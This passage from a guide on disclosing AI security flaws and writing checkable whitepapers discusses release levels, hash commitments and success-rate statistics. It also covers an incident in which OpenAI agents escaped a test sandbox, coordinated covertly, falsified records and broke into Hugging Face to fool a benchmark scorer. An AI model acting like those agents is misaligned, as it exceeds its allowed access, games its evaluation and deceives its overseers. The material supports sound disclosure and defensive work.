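2. **Get a second opinion.** Another researcher can try to reproduce the finding and may notice that the conditions are narrower than the finder thought. CERT/CC can coordinate if several vendors are involved or the vendor has stopped answering, though it can't force anyone to write a patch. The researcher should check the program's confidentiality rules first, because they may still apply after a refusal.

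3. **Set a date for a public warning.** If the vendor has refused outright, there is no reason to wait the full 90 days just because the original plan said so. The vendor should still get a short period to reconsider and prepare customers, and longer if it starts work on a fix. A new wording for a weakness the vendor has already declined to fix doesn't need its own embargo on the general warning.

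4. **Publish the class of flaw before the working example.** If the attack still works, the warning should describe only its effect. Ingber and Ivgi sent their proof-of-concept code to the vendors but had not released it publicly, and customers could still learn which versions to install.

5. **Give users something they can do.** Cohen advises people with AI browsers to assume that someone will hijack the agent, to keep it out of important accounts and to remove any access it doesn't need. He also warns against relying on a box that asks for approval, since Zenity's attack on Claude worked in that mode. Other vendors may be able to help too. In January the password manager 1Password published an advisory and added protective settings, although the weakness was in Comet.

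6. **Print the vendor's reply.** The researcher should ask for a statement and include its date, the product version and the vendor's reasons in its own words. If the vendor says it has fixed the flaw and a retest shows otherwise, the report should give both, with the number of attempts. If the vendor doesn't answer, the report should say when the researcher asked.

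## Deciding how much technical detail to release

After setting a publication date, a researcher still has to decide how much technical detail to release. A bare notice that a flaw exists gives attackers little help, but it also gives customers little to act on. Working exploit code lets people test their own systems, but it also lets attackers break into other people's. Most publications fall between these two, and a researcher can give some readers more detail than others.

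### Six degrees of release

Suppose a researcher finds that an email with hidden instructions can make an AI office assistant send its user's contact list to a stranger. The researcher could publish any of six versions of this finding, each more detailed than the one before.

| What the researcher publishes | What a defender gains | What a reviewer gains | What an attacker gains |
|---|---|---|---|
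| Existence only: the vendor's name and the date of the report | A reason to expect an update | Almost nothing to judge | The knowledge that someone found something |
| Product and effect: this assistant can leak contacts | Enough to update the product, restrict it or stop using it | A claim whose importance they can judge, but not its truth | A target |
| Class of flaw: prompt injection through incoming email | A reason to check other products for the same weakness | A basis for asking whether the finding is new | A place to start looking |
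| Redacted example: a video and success counts, without the working text | A picture of what an attack looks like | Evidence, if they trust the recording | Proof that the effort would pay off |
| Full proof of concept | A way to test their own systems and check the fix | The means to reproduce the result | An attack to copy and adapt |
| Automated tool | Repeated tests of many systems | Success rates over many trials | An attack that takes almost no skill |

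Ordinary users mostly need to know which product is affected and what the attack does. Engineers, reviewers and unskilled attackers gain the most from a full proof of concept. The researcher can therefore publish a redacted example and send the working version privately to the vendor and the reviewers. Some conferences already require authors to share such material. The CoreBreak researchers similarly sent code to the vendors and withheld it from the public.

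Making a demonstration harmless protects ordinary software better than it protects AI agents. An attacker may need to do much more work to turn a program that crashes a browser into one that takes control of it. With a prompt injection, the difficult part is usually getting the agent to follow the injected instructions. If a published injection makes an assistant add a joke to its summary, an attacker may only need to replace the request for a joke with a harmful one.

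### When publication helps defenders more

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, set out a way to judge whether publishing research will prevent more misuse than it causes. They first ask whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from each other, in which case publication adds little danger. They then ask whether attackers would read the research, understand it and have whatever else the attack requires.

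Publication most helps people who are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it, a range Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone". Publishing a finished program extends this zone to people with hardly any skill, and publishing an insight that only a few scientists could have had extends it even to expert attackers.

Defenders may also have the knowledge already, or be unable to use it. For them, Shevlane and Dafoe add three further questions:

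- how many more people will work on a solution after publication
- whether an effective solution exists
- how hard it is to get the solution to everyone who needs it

The answers to these questions favor releasing the details of software flaws. A vendor can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates distribute it. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy protects users less. The case for releasing details is much weaker for mechanical locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to give up master keys, which meant changing locks by hand all over the world.

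Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. However, they were thinking mainly of AI used against people. In one of their examples, a criminal used a synthetic voice to impersonate a chief executive by phone. That attack works because people recognize each other by voice, which no vendor can patch. Their questions apply to AI agents better than their conclusion does, because a flaw in an agent is often more like an ordinary software flaw, where the vendor can at least change the harness.

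They also reject the common excuse that another team will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This is sensible while several teams are still deciding, because otherwise each could publish on the grounds that the others will. It is less convincing once a working attack is public, because withholding a second copy then protects almost nobody.

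#### The staged release of GPT-2

The paper grew out of a dispute about GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions' weights, the trained numbers that make the model work, because it feared people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It released the model in stages and called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure". Two master's students at Brown University then built and published their own version to show that a malicious actor could easily do the same.

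One of the students, Aaron Gokaslan, criticized OpenAI's delay of several months, noting that delays for software flaws often last about a month. Software vendors use that month to write a patch, but no patch could stop readers from believing fake reviews, so the usual software delay was a poor guide to how long OpenAI should wait.

### Three flaws with different fixes

If the vendor has fixed the email flaw on its own servers, the published text no longer works against that product, and engineers elsewhere can use it to test their own assistants. Publishing a full proof of concept is then usually justified, but the researcher should first test the fix with reworded instructions, try the text on competing products, and give those vendors time to respond.

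If the assistant runs on customers' computers, the fix protects only those who install it. The researcher should immediately publish the product's name, the flaw's effect and the number of the fixed version, so that customers have a reason to update. Delaying the proof of concept, as Project Zero does for 30 days, helps only against attackers who can't work out the flaw by comparing the old and new versions.

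AI models make that reconstruction easier. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report that an Anthropic model wrote working exploits from only a CVE identifier and a reference to the code change that fixed the flaw. They say this used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks per flaw. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training also asked the model to find serious flaws overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

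Such models change both ends of the Goldilocks zone. They let people with little skill do more with a brief description, so even a cautious publication is riskier. The same people might also find the flaw without any publication, which makes secrecy less useful. A researcher can't easily tell which effect is larger for a given flaw, but both are reasons for a short delay.

If nobody can fix the flaw, unskilled attackers could keep using a full example indefinitely, so it should go only to the vendor and to people building defenses. The public warning can name just the product, the effect and the class of flaw. The case for publishing the full example is stronger when criminals are already using the attack, as with the malicious skills that Zenity exposed, because defenders can then search their records for the published text.

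### How quickly attackers use published flaws

In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026) counted 495 software flaws added to a list of known exploited vulnerabilities in the first half of the year. His employer, VulnCheck, owns the list and sells data on such flaws. Attackers had begun exploiting 23 percent of them on or before the day the CVE record appeared, down from 29 percent in 2025. The median time from the CVE record to known exploitation fell from 120 days to 80.

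Garrity's other figures are less alarming than the lower median, which seems to show that attackers are getting faster. About 200 flaws were exploited within 31 days of their CVE record, in line with the 194 he gives for 2025 and the 196 for 2024, while the number of new CVE records rose 45 percent in six months. The median also includes old flaws. In VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), 148 of the 495 flaws had been public for more than a year. If attackers exploited fewer old flaws, the median would fall even if they exploited new ones no faster.

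Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, estimated in *M-Trends 2026* that the mean time to exploit a vulnerability in 2025 was minus seven days, so on average exploitation began a week before the patch (Kutscher, 2026). The mean was 63 days in 2018 and minus one day in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Mandiant counts from the patch and VulnCheck from the CVE record, so their figures aren't directly comparable. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months can also lower the mean considerably.

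#### What the figures can show about publication as a cause

Much of the exploitation in both data sets came before publication, so publication can't have caused it, although VulnCheck's share is uncertain. VulnCheck uses the CVE date as a stand-in for the day defenders learn of a flaw. Garrity explained in Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026) that some flaws had appeared in public advisories before they had a CVE record. So some attacks that seem to precede publication may have followed it.

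Publication may also attract more attackers after the first ones. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint before a patch existed, and three more did so after patches came out in late July. The later groups may have learned from the patch, from press coverage or from the earlier attacks, and we can't tell which from the number of groups.

Attackers don't always need public exploit code. VulnCheck (2026) found that about a third of the flaws used in ransomware attacks in 2025 still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. Public code also doesn't always lead to attacks. Flashpoint, another seller of threat data, reports in its *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) that 19 percent of 21,667 flaws disclosed in the first half of 2026, or about 4,100, had public or functional exploit code. It saw attackers exploit 239 flaws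 in the same period. Even if all 239 had public code, they would make up less than 6 percent of the flaws that did. The true share may be higher, since nobody sees every attack. VulnCheck also warns that some of the new exploit code is AI-generated and doesn't work.

Serious flaws in popular products attract both researchers who publish code and criminals who want to break in, so published code and attacks would often occur together even if neither caused the other. Isolating the effect of detail would require comparing similar flaws that researchers had disclosed in different amounts of detail, and none of these reports does so. The data also covers mostly ordinary software. Only 28 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws are in AI products, and the count would not normally include a prompt injection without a CVE record.

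The figures give a good reason to warn customers promptly, since attackers often have a head start. The figures don't show how long a researcher should withhold a proof of concept.

### Proving possession without publishing

A researcher who withholds a report may want to prove later that it existed. They can do this with a hash commitment, which means publishing a fingerprint of the report now and the report itself later.

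1. The researcher saves the finished report as a file and adds a long random string to it. Without the string, an outsider who suspected what a short report contained could fingerprint one guess after another until one matched.
2. The researcher runs the file through a public hash function, such as SHA-3, which turns a file of any size into a fingerprint of fixed length.
3. The researcher publishes the fingerprint somewhere with a date they can't alter, such as the archive of a public mailing list.
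4. After the fix or the end of the embargo, the researcher publishes the original file.
5. Anyone can run that file through the same function and check that the fingerprints match.

If *m* is the file and *H* the hash function, the researcher publishes the fingerprint *h* = *H*(*m*). Nobody can feasibly work backward from *h* to *m*, so the fingerprint doesn't reveal the flaw. The researcher also can't feasibly find a different file with the same fingerprint, so they can't substitute a better report later. Because any edit changes the fingerprint, the researcher must keep the exact file, mistakes included, and put corrections in a separate document.

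A match proves that someone had this file by the date of the fingerprint. It doesn't prove that the flaw is real, which readers can judge only once they have the report. Nor does it prove that the researcher found the flaw, since anyone can fingerprint another person's report. A dishonest researcher could also publish fingerprints of a hundred guesses and later reveal only the three that were right. Readers can guard against this by asking how many fingerprints the researcher has published and what happened to the rest.

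### Anthropic's unpatched findings

Anthropic made commitments of this kind when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Carlini, Cheng and their colleagues wrote that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities and that more than 99 percent of what it had found was still unpatched. Readers therefore could not check most of the claim.

Carlini and colleagues released more detail about some findings than others. They gave a full technical account of some patched flaws, including one that had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years. For an unpatched flaw in software that runs virtual machines, they described the effect and the general type of error but didn't name the product. They published SHA-3 fingerprints for that flaw and for other unpatched ones, including flaws in web browsers, operating systems and a smartphone's lock screen. They promised to replace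 each fingerprint with the document behind it within 90 plus 45 days of reporting the flaw to the affected party.

Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that the fingerprints don't prove anything about what the files contain, and that "they could be empty". Better evidence comes from outside contractors, who reviewed 198 of the model's vulnerability reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89 percent of them. However, Anthropic paid the contractors and sends them the findings it has already ranked as most severe, so the result may not hold for the thousands of others.

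The promised dates are also not entirely firm. Anthropic said in its main announcement that it would reveal the details once a fix was in place, which conflicts with the 135-day limit in its technical post if a flaw is still unfixed by then. The 135 days begin when Anthropic reports the flaw, so a finding that it has fingerprinted but not yet reported has no reveal date.

#### The public ledger

In May, Anthropic opened a dashboard that counts the vulnerabilities it has disclosed. By 22 May the total was 1,596, in 281 open-source projects, according to Coopersmith (2026), in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. The dashboard includes a ledger of SHA-3-512 hashes, each computed from a finding's details, and records whether Anthropic has revealed those details, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard*. That month Anthropic also began letting the companies in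 Project Glasswing publish flaws they had found with Mythos, according to ITPro's *Anthropic lets Glasswing partners publicly share Mythos flaws*.

In his midyear study, Garrity reported that the ledger still had only its original 1,611 entries and that Anthropic had published no new details, even though more than 150 findings were past Anthropic's own deadlines. Anthropic then began publishing details of findings whose disclosure period had ended. In a later check, VulnCheck found 202 fixed findings in the ledger, while the dashboard showed 421 patched ones. Different counting rules might explain part of the gap, but readers can't know unless Anthropic says so.

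This kind of outside check is the main benefit of a public ledger. If Anthropic had only said that it would publish details later, nobody could have counted the overdue ones. Readers still need to know what each total counts. Anthropic's dashboard later listed 37,966 "candidates", which may turn out not to be flaws, and outside security firms had reviewed only 6,376 of them.

Fingerprints also don't protect the people who use the software. VulnCheck pointed out that Anthropic had reported less than 10 percent of its findings to maintainers, and that other researchers may find the same flaws in the meantime. A fingerprint could show that Anthropic knew about a flaw first, but it would not have protected the maintainer.

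### PromptLock

Researchers sometimes release more than they intended. In 2025 a team at New York University's Tandon School of Engineering built prototype ransomware, malicious software that locks or steals files and demands payment. The prototype used a language model to write parts of its code as it ran. During final testing, the team uploaded it to VirusTotal, a Google service that scans files with many antivirus programs. The team didn't clearly mark the upload as academic work, according to iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware*.

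Anton Cherepanov of the antivirus company ESET found the file during his daily review of new uploads. On 26 August 2025, ESET announced "the first known AI-powered ransomware" and named it PromptLock. In a more careful press release the next day, ESET (2025) said it considered PromptLock a proof of concept, though it called the threat "very real". It had seen no attacks, and Cherepanov said in an interview that the version ESET had examined did not pose a serious threat.

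According to NYU Tandon's *AI-Powered Ransomware That Sparked Concern Was NYU's Work*, ESET learned of the prototype's origin two days after its announcement. ESET dated its public update 3 September, about a week after the announcement. Both dates could be right if ESET took a few days to publish the news. In the update, ESET said the news supported its view of PromptLock as a proof of concept, and that the samples were still the first known case of AI-powered ransomware.

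Md Raz, the study's lead author, told iTnews that the alarm rested on an "erroneous belief" that the prototype was ransomware in the wild. That fairly describes some of the reaction, but not ESET's press release. Still, ESET's headline was much more alarming than its assessment, and readers who saw only the headline could easily have thought criminals were using the program.

The team's own paper also gave an incomplete account. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) says that the researchers never deployed the material outside controlled test environments and that "no usable ransomware samples were released". Yet ESET had obtained samples from a service outside the university. The quoted statement may still be true, since it specifies "usable" samples and iTnews reports that the prototype didn't work outside the laboratory. But the paper should have disclosed the upload, because readers would want to know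 that outsiders had the program.

According to CyberScoop's *NYU team behind AI-powered malware dubbed ‘PromptLock’*, the researchers withheld scripts, requests to the model and other material that they feared attackers might use. Raz called the upload a "stroke of luck" because the publicity got people talking about defenses. But the upload also forced the team to announce the project earlier than planned, and other analysts had to investigate a threat that didn't exist.

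Real malware that queries language models during an attack has since appeared, as Kutscher notes. NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection* presents this as confirmation of the team's warning. The malware's appearance doesn't show that the attackers learned from PromptLock, because they could have had the same idea independently.

#### Labeling samples and telling analysts

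Researchers should treat uploading a file to a public scanning service as releasing it. If possible, they should test against antivirus products on an isolated machine instead. If they need the service, they should include the names of the institution and project and a contact address in the file. If a label inside the file might help a scanner recognize it and so spoil a detection test, they can put the label in a public comment beside the upload and send the file's hash to the main antivirus companies beforehand.

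An analyst can't rely on a label alone, because a criminal could copy one. The contact should be someone at the institution who can confirm the project quickly, including during the week of a conference. The researcher can also register fingerprints of every test version with a coordinator such as CERT/CC before uploading anything. An analyst who finds a suspicious file could then check within minutes whether it matches a registered research sample.

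Analysts who find an unexplained sample often can't identify its maker. ESET, for example, knew only that someone in the United States had uploaded the sample it found. Analysts can still use the headline or first sentence to say where they found a sample and what harm it is known to have caused. ESET's readers would have known how worried to be if its report had opened with "Found on a scanning service, with no known victims."

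## Writing a whitepaper whose claims can be checked

Authors can publish a whitepaper without outside review, so readers must check its claims themselves. They can do this only if the authors explain what they tested, how, and how many times. Without those details, "We hijacked the assistant" could describe a flaw that affects every customer or one that appears only after a user switches off every safeguard.

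The table below lists what a whitepaper should report. Its examples again use the imaginary office assistant that sends out its user's contacts after reading a stranger's email.

| What to report | Example | Why readers need it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat model: who attacks whom, and what they want | A stranger wants a user's contact list | To judge whether they face such an attacker |
| Attacker's starting access | The user's email address, but no password | An attack that starts from a stolen password is much less surprising |
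| Product version and test dates | Version 5.2, 2 to 4 March 2026 | The vendor may have changed the product since |
| Settings and permissions | Defaults, which let the assistant read and send mail without asking | Customers with stricter settings may be safe |
| Number of attempts | 20, each in a new session | To tell a reliable attack from a lucky one |
| Baseline | 20 sessions with the same email minus the hidden instructions | To see whether the instructions caused the leak |
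| Effect | The assistant sent 50 invented contacts to an outside address | "Compromised" could mean a rude reply or a stolen file |
| Disclosure timeline | Reported 5 March, fixed 20 April, published 3 June | To know whether users are still exposed |
| Vendor's reply | Quoted in full, with its date | The vendor may dispute the result or know of a condition the authors missed |
| Limits | One email, in English, on one account | To avoid applying the result to cases nobody tested |
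| Funding and commercial interest | The authors' employer sells email filters | To know which claims to check hardest |

It is easy to forget the baseline, which is how the assistant behaves without an attack. If it sometimes shares contacts even then, the product has a different fault, and the authors would be wrong to blame the email. Authors who claim that their attack works better than an older one should also run the older one on the same version of the assistant with the same settings.

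A weak version of the finding might read: "Our team fully compromised a leading AI assistant with a single email." The authors could replace it with this:

"From 2 to 4 March 2026 we tested version 5.2 with default settings. We sent one email with hidden instructions to a test account and asked the assistant to summarize the inbox. In 14 of 20 new sessions, it sent all 50 of the account's invented contacts to an address we controlled. When we removed the instructions from the email, it sent nothing in 20 sessions. We did not test other wordings or stricter settings."

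The second version drops "fully compromised" because the attack reached only the contacts. The vendor can repeat the test and show whether any sentence in it is wrong, which nobody could do with the first version. If the authors withhold the email's text, they should say who has received it, and they can publish a hash commitment to prove later that they haven't changed it.

### How much a success rate tells readers

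A language model's output is usually partly random, so an email that fools an agent in one session may fail in the next. One success proves that the attack is possible, which may be reason enough for the vendor to act, but it is weak evidence of how often the attack works.

Suppose an attack works 5 percent of the time. A researcher who tries it 40 times has about an 87 percent chance of filming at least one success, and a video of that success will look the same as a video of an attack that always works.

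Reporting the number of attempts solves only part of this problem, because a small test leaves a wide range of possible rates. One common way to calculate the range is the Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin B. Wilson published in 1927. If an attack succeeds *k* times in *n* runs and *p* = *k*/*n*, the two ends of the interval are

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

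For a 95 percent interval, *z* is 1.96. If researchers used this method on many separate tests, roughly 95 percent of their intervals would contain the true rate.

With 3 successes in 10 runs, *p* is 0.3 and the formula becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, which gives an interval from about 11 percent to about 60 percent. Reporting only that "the attack works 30 percent of the time" makes the result look much more precise than it is.

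| Result | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 30% | 11% to 60% |
| 30 of 100 | 30% | 22% to 40% |
| 14 of 20 | 70% | 48% to 85% |
| 0 of 30 | 0% | 0% to 11% |

OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty requires a prompt injection to work at least 50% of the time. An injection that works in 14 of 20 attempts has a 70% success rate, but the 95% confidence interval starts slightly below 50%, so a careful researcher would run more attempts before claiming to meet the requirement.

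A test with no successes is also weaker evidence than it looks. If the true success rate is 10 percent, the chance of 30 failures in a row is 0.9³⁰, or about 4 percent, so a vendor with that result can't rule out a rate near 10 percent. At that rate, an attacker who sends seven emails has a better than even chance that at least one works. Lowering the upper limit to about 1 percent would take around 300 runs without a success.

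Vendors can make the same mistake when they compare results before and after a fix. If an attack succeeded 3 times in 10 before the fix and once in 10 afterwards, the vendor might announce that it cut the risk by two thirds. But the interval for 1 in 10 runs from about 2 to 40 percent and mostly overlaps with the interval for 3 in 10, so the fix may have done nothing.

#### Independent runs

These calculations assume that every run has the same chance of success and doesn't affect the others. Ten requests in one conversation don't meet this assumption, because an agent that has obeyed the hidden instructions once may see that and obey them again. The chance of success also changes if the vendor updates the model halfway through the test. Authors should start each run in a new session, reset the test account, and record any change in the model's version.

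Readers also learn less from repeated runs of one scenario than from runs of different scenarios. Anthropic's test of Claude in Chrome used 129 attack scenarios and ran each ten times per configuration, for a total of 1,290 runs per configuration. If one scenario is easy, all ten of its runs will probably succeed, so a confidence interval that treats the runs as 1,290 independent attacks would be too narrow. Authors can report the rate for each scenario as well as the total.

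#### Choosing the best attempt

Researchers often try many wordings and report the one that worked best. Suppose someone writes 20 versions of an email, each with a true success rate of 10 percent, and tests each version ten times. There is about a 77 percent chance that at least one version succeeds three or more times. If the whitepaper reports only that version, readers will see a rate of 30 percent or more for an attack that works 10 percent of the time. The Wilson interval doesn't correct for this, because it is calculated only from the reported version's ten tests.

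It is reasonable to search for the most effective wording for an attack, since a real attacker would do the same. But the researcher should then test that wording in a new set of runs, report the success rate from those runs alone, and state how many wordings they tried.

### Six weeks of publications about one incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could exploit software flaws. Without OpenAI intending it, agents running on two of the models escaped their isolated test environment, reached the internet, and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

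The first public account was Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July. The company reported that an AI agent had reached some internal datasets and credentials, and that it had more than 17,000 recorded events to study. It did not know which model was responsible, and it was still checking whether the intrusion had affected customers' data. The notice was still useful because users could follow its advice to replace their access tokens before either question was answered.

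On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were responsible and called its findings preliminary. Hugging Face then published a detailed technical timeline. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the summary, in which Hugging Face says it recovered about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July.

Two OpenAI employees, Eric Wallace and Michael Dalton, revealed at Black Hat on 5 August that the agents had coordinated through an internal "message board" and had also attacked OpenAI's own infrastructure, according to SC Media (2026). OpenAI had meant the agents to work separately. If agents share discoveries, their runs are not independent, and a benchmark success rate calculated from those runs would be hard to interpret.

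The video came out the next day. Willison (2026) used it to write a timeline in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*. He wasn't sure whether the early May events the speakers described happened during a training run or an evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had begun "testing" the model. OpenAI's written report later made clear that the 8 May event took place during training.

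OpenAI published that report on 26 August. Alongside it, METR and Redwood Research, two organizations that study the risks of AI systems, published a joint report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). OpenAI's report is 37 pages long and the joint report is 91, according to *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026).

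| Authors | What they could see | What they could not see directly |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Its own logs, and agent logs it recovered from an outside machine the agents had used | OpenAI's systems and, at first, which model was responsible |
| OpenAI | Its own systems, models, training runs and staff | Hugging Face's internal logs, beyond what Hugging Face shared |
| METR and Redwood Research | More than 70,000 messages and files, about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, and nine OpenAI researchers | OpenAI's infrastructure and the main model, which they could not question |

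#### What outsiders could confirm

Readers outside these organizations could check only a small part of the story. The clearest public evidence concerned Artifactory, the package-storage program that the agents had exploited to reach the internet. Willison's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) finds eight CVEs credited to OpenAI in the release notes from JFrog, which makes Artifactory. noze's *OpenAI and Hugging Face at Black Hat 2026*, written after the talk, counts nine and calls them "the verifiable part".

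These records show that JFrog accepted the flaws as real, but the agents may not have used every one. OpenAI had also reported flaws that its models found during a later review, so counting the CVEs could easily overstate how many unknown flaws the agents had exploited.

The two companies' records also support each other. OpenAI says it found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and that Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of them after the intrusion. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its own investigation. Readers have only OpenAI's account of this exchange, but Hugging Face had its own evidence and could have objected if the account was wrong.

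The two reports of 26 August are not fully independent. OpenAI used METR and Redwood's findings in its own report, so when the two reports agree, readers may be seeing the same finding twice. Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and their assignment did not include checking its claims or those in the Black Hat talk.

Wijk and colleagues were unusually open about problems with their evidence. At least 96 of the 1,300 records contained commands or results that the agents had deliberately falsified. The cases the researchers found were small, obvious tests, but they might have missed more skillful falsifications.

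They also had too much material to read in six days at OpenAI, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. They found no case of it lying but could not rule that out. Authors who use a model to sort evidence for a whitepaper should name the model and state how much of its work a person checked.

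They checked how complete their records were by choosing 100 messages at random and trying to trace each to the agent that had written it. They concluded that the agents in their records had produced well over 95 percent of the relevant activity on the board. This is a good check, but a sample of 100 can't establish the figure very precisely. Even if 99 traces succeeded, the Wilson interval would start just under 95 percent.

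#### Where the accounts differ

The accounts differ most clearly on why the agents attacked Hugging Face. In the summary Schneier quotes, Hugging Face says it believed the agents wanted to steal the benchmark's solutions, and OpenAI gave the same explanation on 21 July. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out, within hours of setting up their main message board, how to generate the solutions. The agents mistakenly believed that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the solutions, so they broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scorer.

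Hugging Face could see which files the agents took, and the names of five datasets suggested a connection with the benchmark. This evidence fits either explanation. METR and Redwood could read the agents' recorded reasoning, which is more direct evidence of motive, though a model had summarized much of it for them. The difference between the explanations matters to anyone who designs such tests, because protecting the answers more carefully would not have removed this motive.

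OpenAI's account of the escape also changed. On 21 July it wrote that the models had moved through its research environment until they reached a machine with internet access. In its August report, it wrote that the agents had reached the internet through Artifactory itself, and it described their wider attack on its infrastructure as separate from the events that led to Hugging Face.

The first statement also made OpenAI's monitoring look better than the later report supports. In July, OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, and credited Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the attack on Hugging Face's systems. In August, it disclosed that an alert on 27 June had led staff to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board, and that the staff on call had advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. OpenAI did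 not realize until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face's notice, that its agents might have attacked Hugging Face.

Some statements were accurate but narrow. On 28 July OpenAI said that no models planned for upcoming release were "involved in exploiting Hugging Face". Its August report adds that a third model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, took part in an attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure on 19 July. OpenAI describes this as a distinct model that it did not intend to release. The statements are consistent, but a reader who thought the first covered the whole incident would have missed the third model.

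Smaller differences came from condensing events. In his timeline, Willison put the Artifactory outage and OpenAI's report to JFrog under 4 July. OpenAI dates the outage to late that day and the report to 6 July. Sources also differ on when Hugging Face released its technical timeline. The security company Elastic gives 27 July and Forlini gives 29 July, although Willison had linked to the timeline on 28 July. Authors can avoid this confusion by printing the date and version on the document.

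OpenAI dated the updates it added to its first statement, so readers can see what it knew at each stage. Dubach argues in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that such changes to the claims would have been a failure of public reporting only if OpenAI had made them silently.

### Comparing security vendors, AI developers and independent researchers

Who writes a whitepaper affects what it can establish and what it is likely to leave out. The last column below is a judgment based on cases like these, and individual whitepapers may do better.

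| Author | Access | Incentive | Details often missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security vendor | Products on sale, public accounts and sometimes its own customers' records | To sell protection | Failed attempts, false alarms and free remedies |
| AI developer | Its own models, training records and internal logs | To protect its reputation, trade secrets and legal position | Exact prompts, training details and raw logs |
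| Independent researcher | Products on sale, or whatever the developer agrees to share | To gain recognition and keep future access | Anything the access agreement forbids |

#### Security vendors

Elastic used public accounts of the Hugging Face intrusion to match each stage with a detection rule in its own products. Such a list shows customers which rules to turn on. But having a rule for a stage doesn't prove that the rule would have raised an alarm in time. To support that claim, a vendor should replay the recorded events, report how many its rules detected, and count the false alarms during a normal week.

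Vendors that find flaws themselves often have better evidence, as Zenity and Novee did, because they tested the products directly. They are often tempted to describe the most alarming result without the conditions it required. Readers can check whether the paper gives the number of attempts and a remedy that doesn't involve buying anything.

Industry associations also publish whitepapers, and a long list of reviewers may make these look better verified than they are. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), released on 27 July, was by its own account reviewed by hundreds of chief information security officers. Such reviewers can judge whether the advice is practical, but they can't confirm what happened unless they have the logs. OpenAI did not publicly describe the message board until nine days after the report's release.

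#### AI developers

A developer can see things that nobody else can, including its internal alerts and earlier versions of a model. Its account therefore has value despite its self-interest. OpenAI's August report, for example, contains several facts that embarrass the company. A company has a reason to leave such facts out, so they are usually more credible than its reassurances.

Forlini notes that OpenAI's report omits code, the agents' prompt and the examples of real messages that OpenAI staff had shown at Black Hat. Hugging Face's timeline is slightly shorter but includes code and evidence from its systems. OpenAI may have left out code to avoid helping attackers, but this is a weaker reason for withholding the prompt. OpenAI had said that the evaluation prompts models to pursue "advanced exploitation using complex attack paths", but without the exact wording, readers can't judge how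 far the agents went beyond their instructions.

OpenAI also mentions in its introduction that the agents made "a variety of other unsuccessful" attempts, but doesn't say how many. Readers would judge the agents' skill differently after ten failures than after ten thousand.

#### Independent researchers

Independent researchers have no product to defend, but they may depend on a developer for their evidence. Wijk and colleagues took no payment from OpenAI but used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models for their analysis. OpenAI set the dates they could investigate and could remove any non-public information from their report. Their private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public one.

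They acknowledged in a footnote that they wanted AI companies to keep inviting outside investigators, and that this wish affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions. Readers can believe them and still expect a gentler tone than if OpenAI had no say over future access.

The agreed questions also limited what the researchers could find. The questions covered the agents' actions, reasoning and collaboration, but not how the behavior arose in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. According to The Decoder, METR had earlier argued that a full investigation should cover both, and acknowledged that it could take weeks or months. The joint report's lack of criticism on these points is therefore not evidence that OpenAI handled them well.

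Any author with an access agreement could copy the statement on the first page of their report that, except where noted, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions". The authors marked removed passages and paraphrased quotations in the text. If a whitepaper about a company's private data has no such statement, readers should ask whether the company could delete anything before publication.

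## Getting a talk through an industry conference's review

Researchers apply to speak at Black Hat by filling in a form about the talk months in advance. The review board decides mainly from the answers, often before the researcher has made any slides. It may therefore reject a good finding that is badly explained or accept a weak one that sounds convincing.

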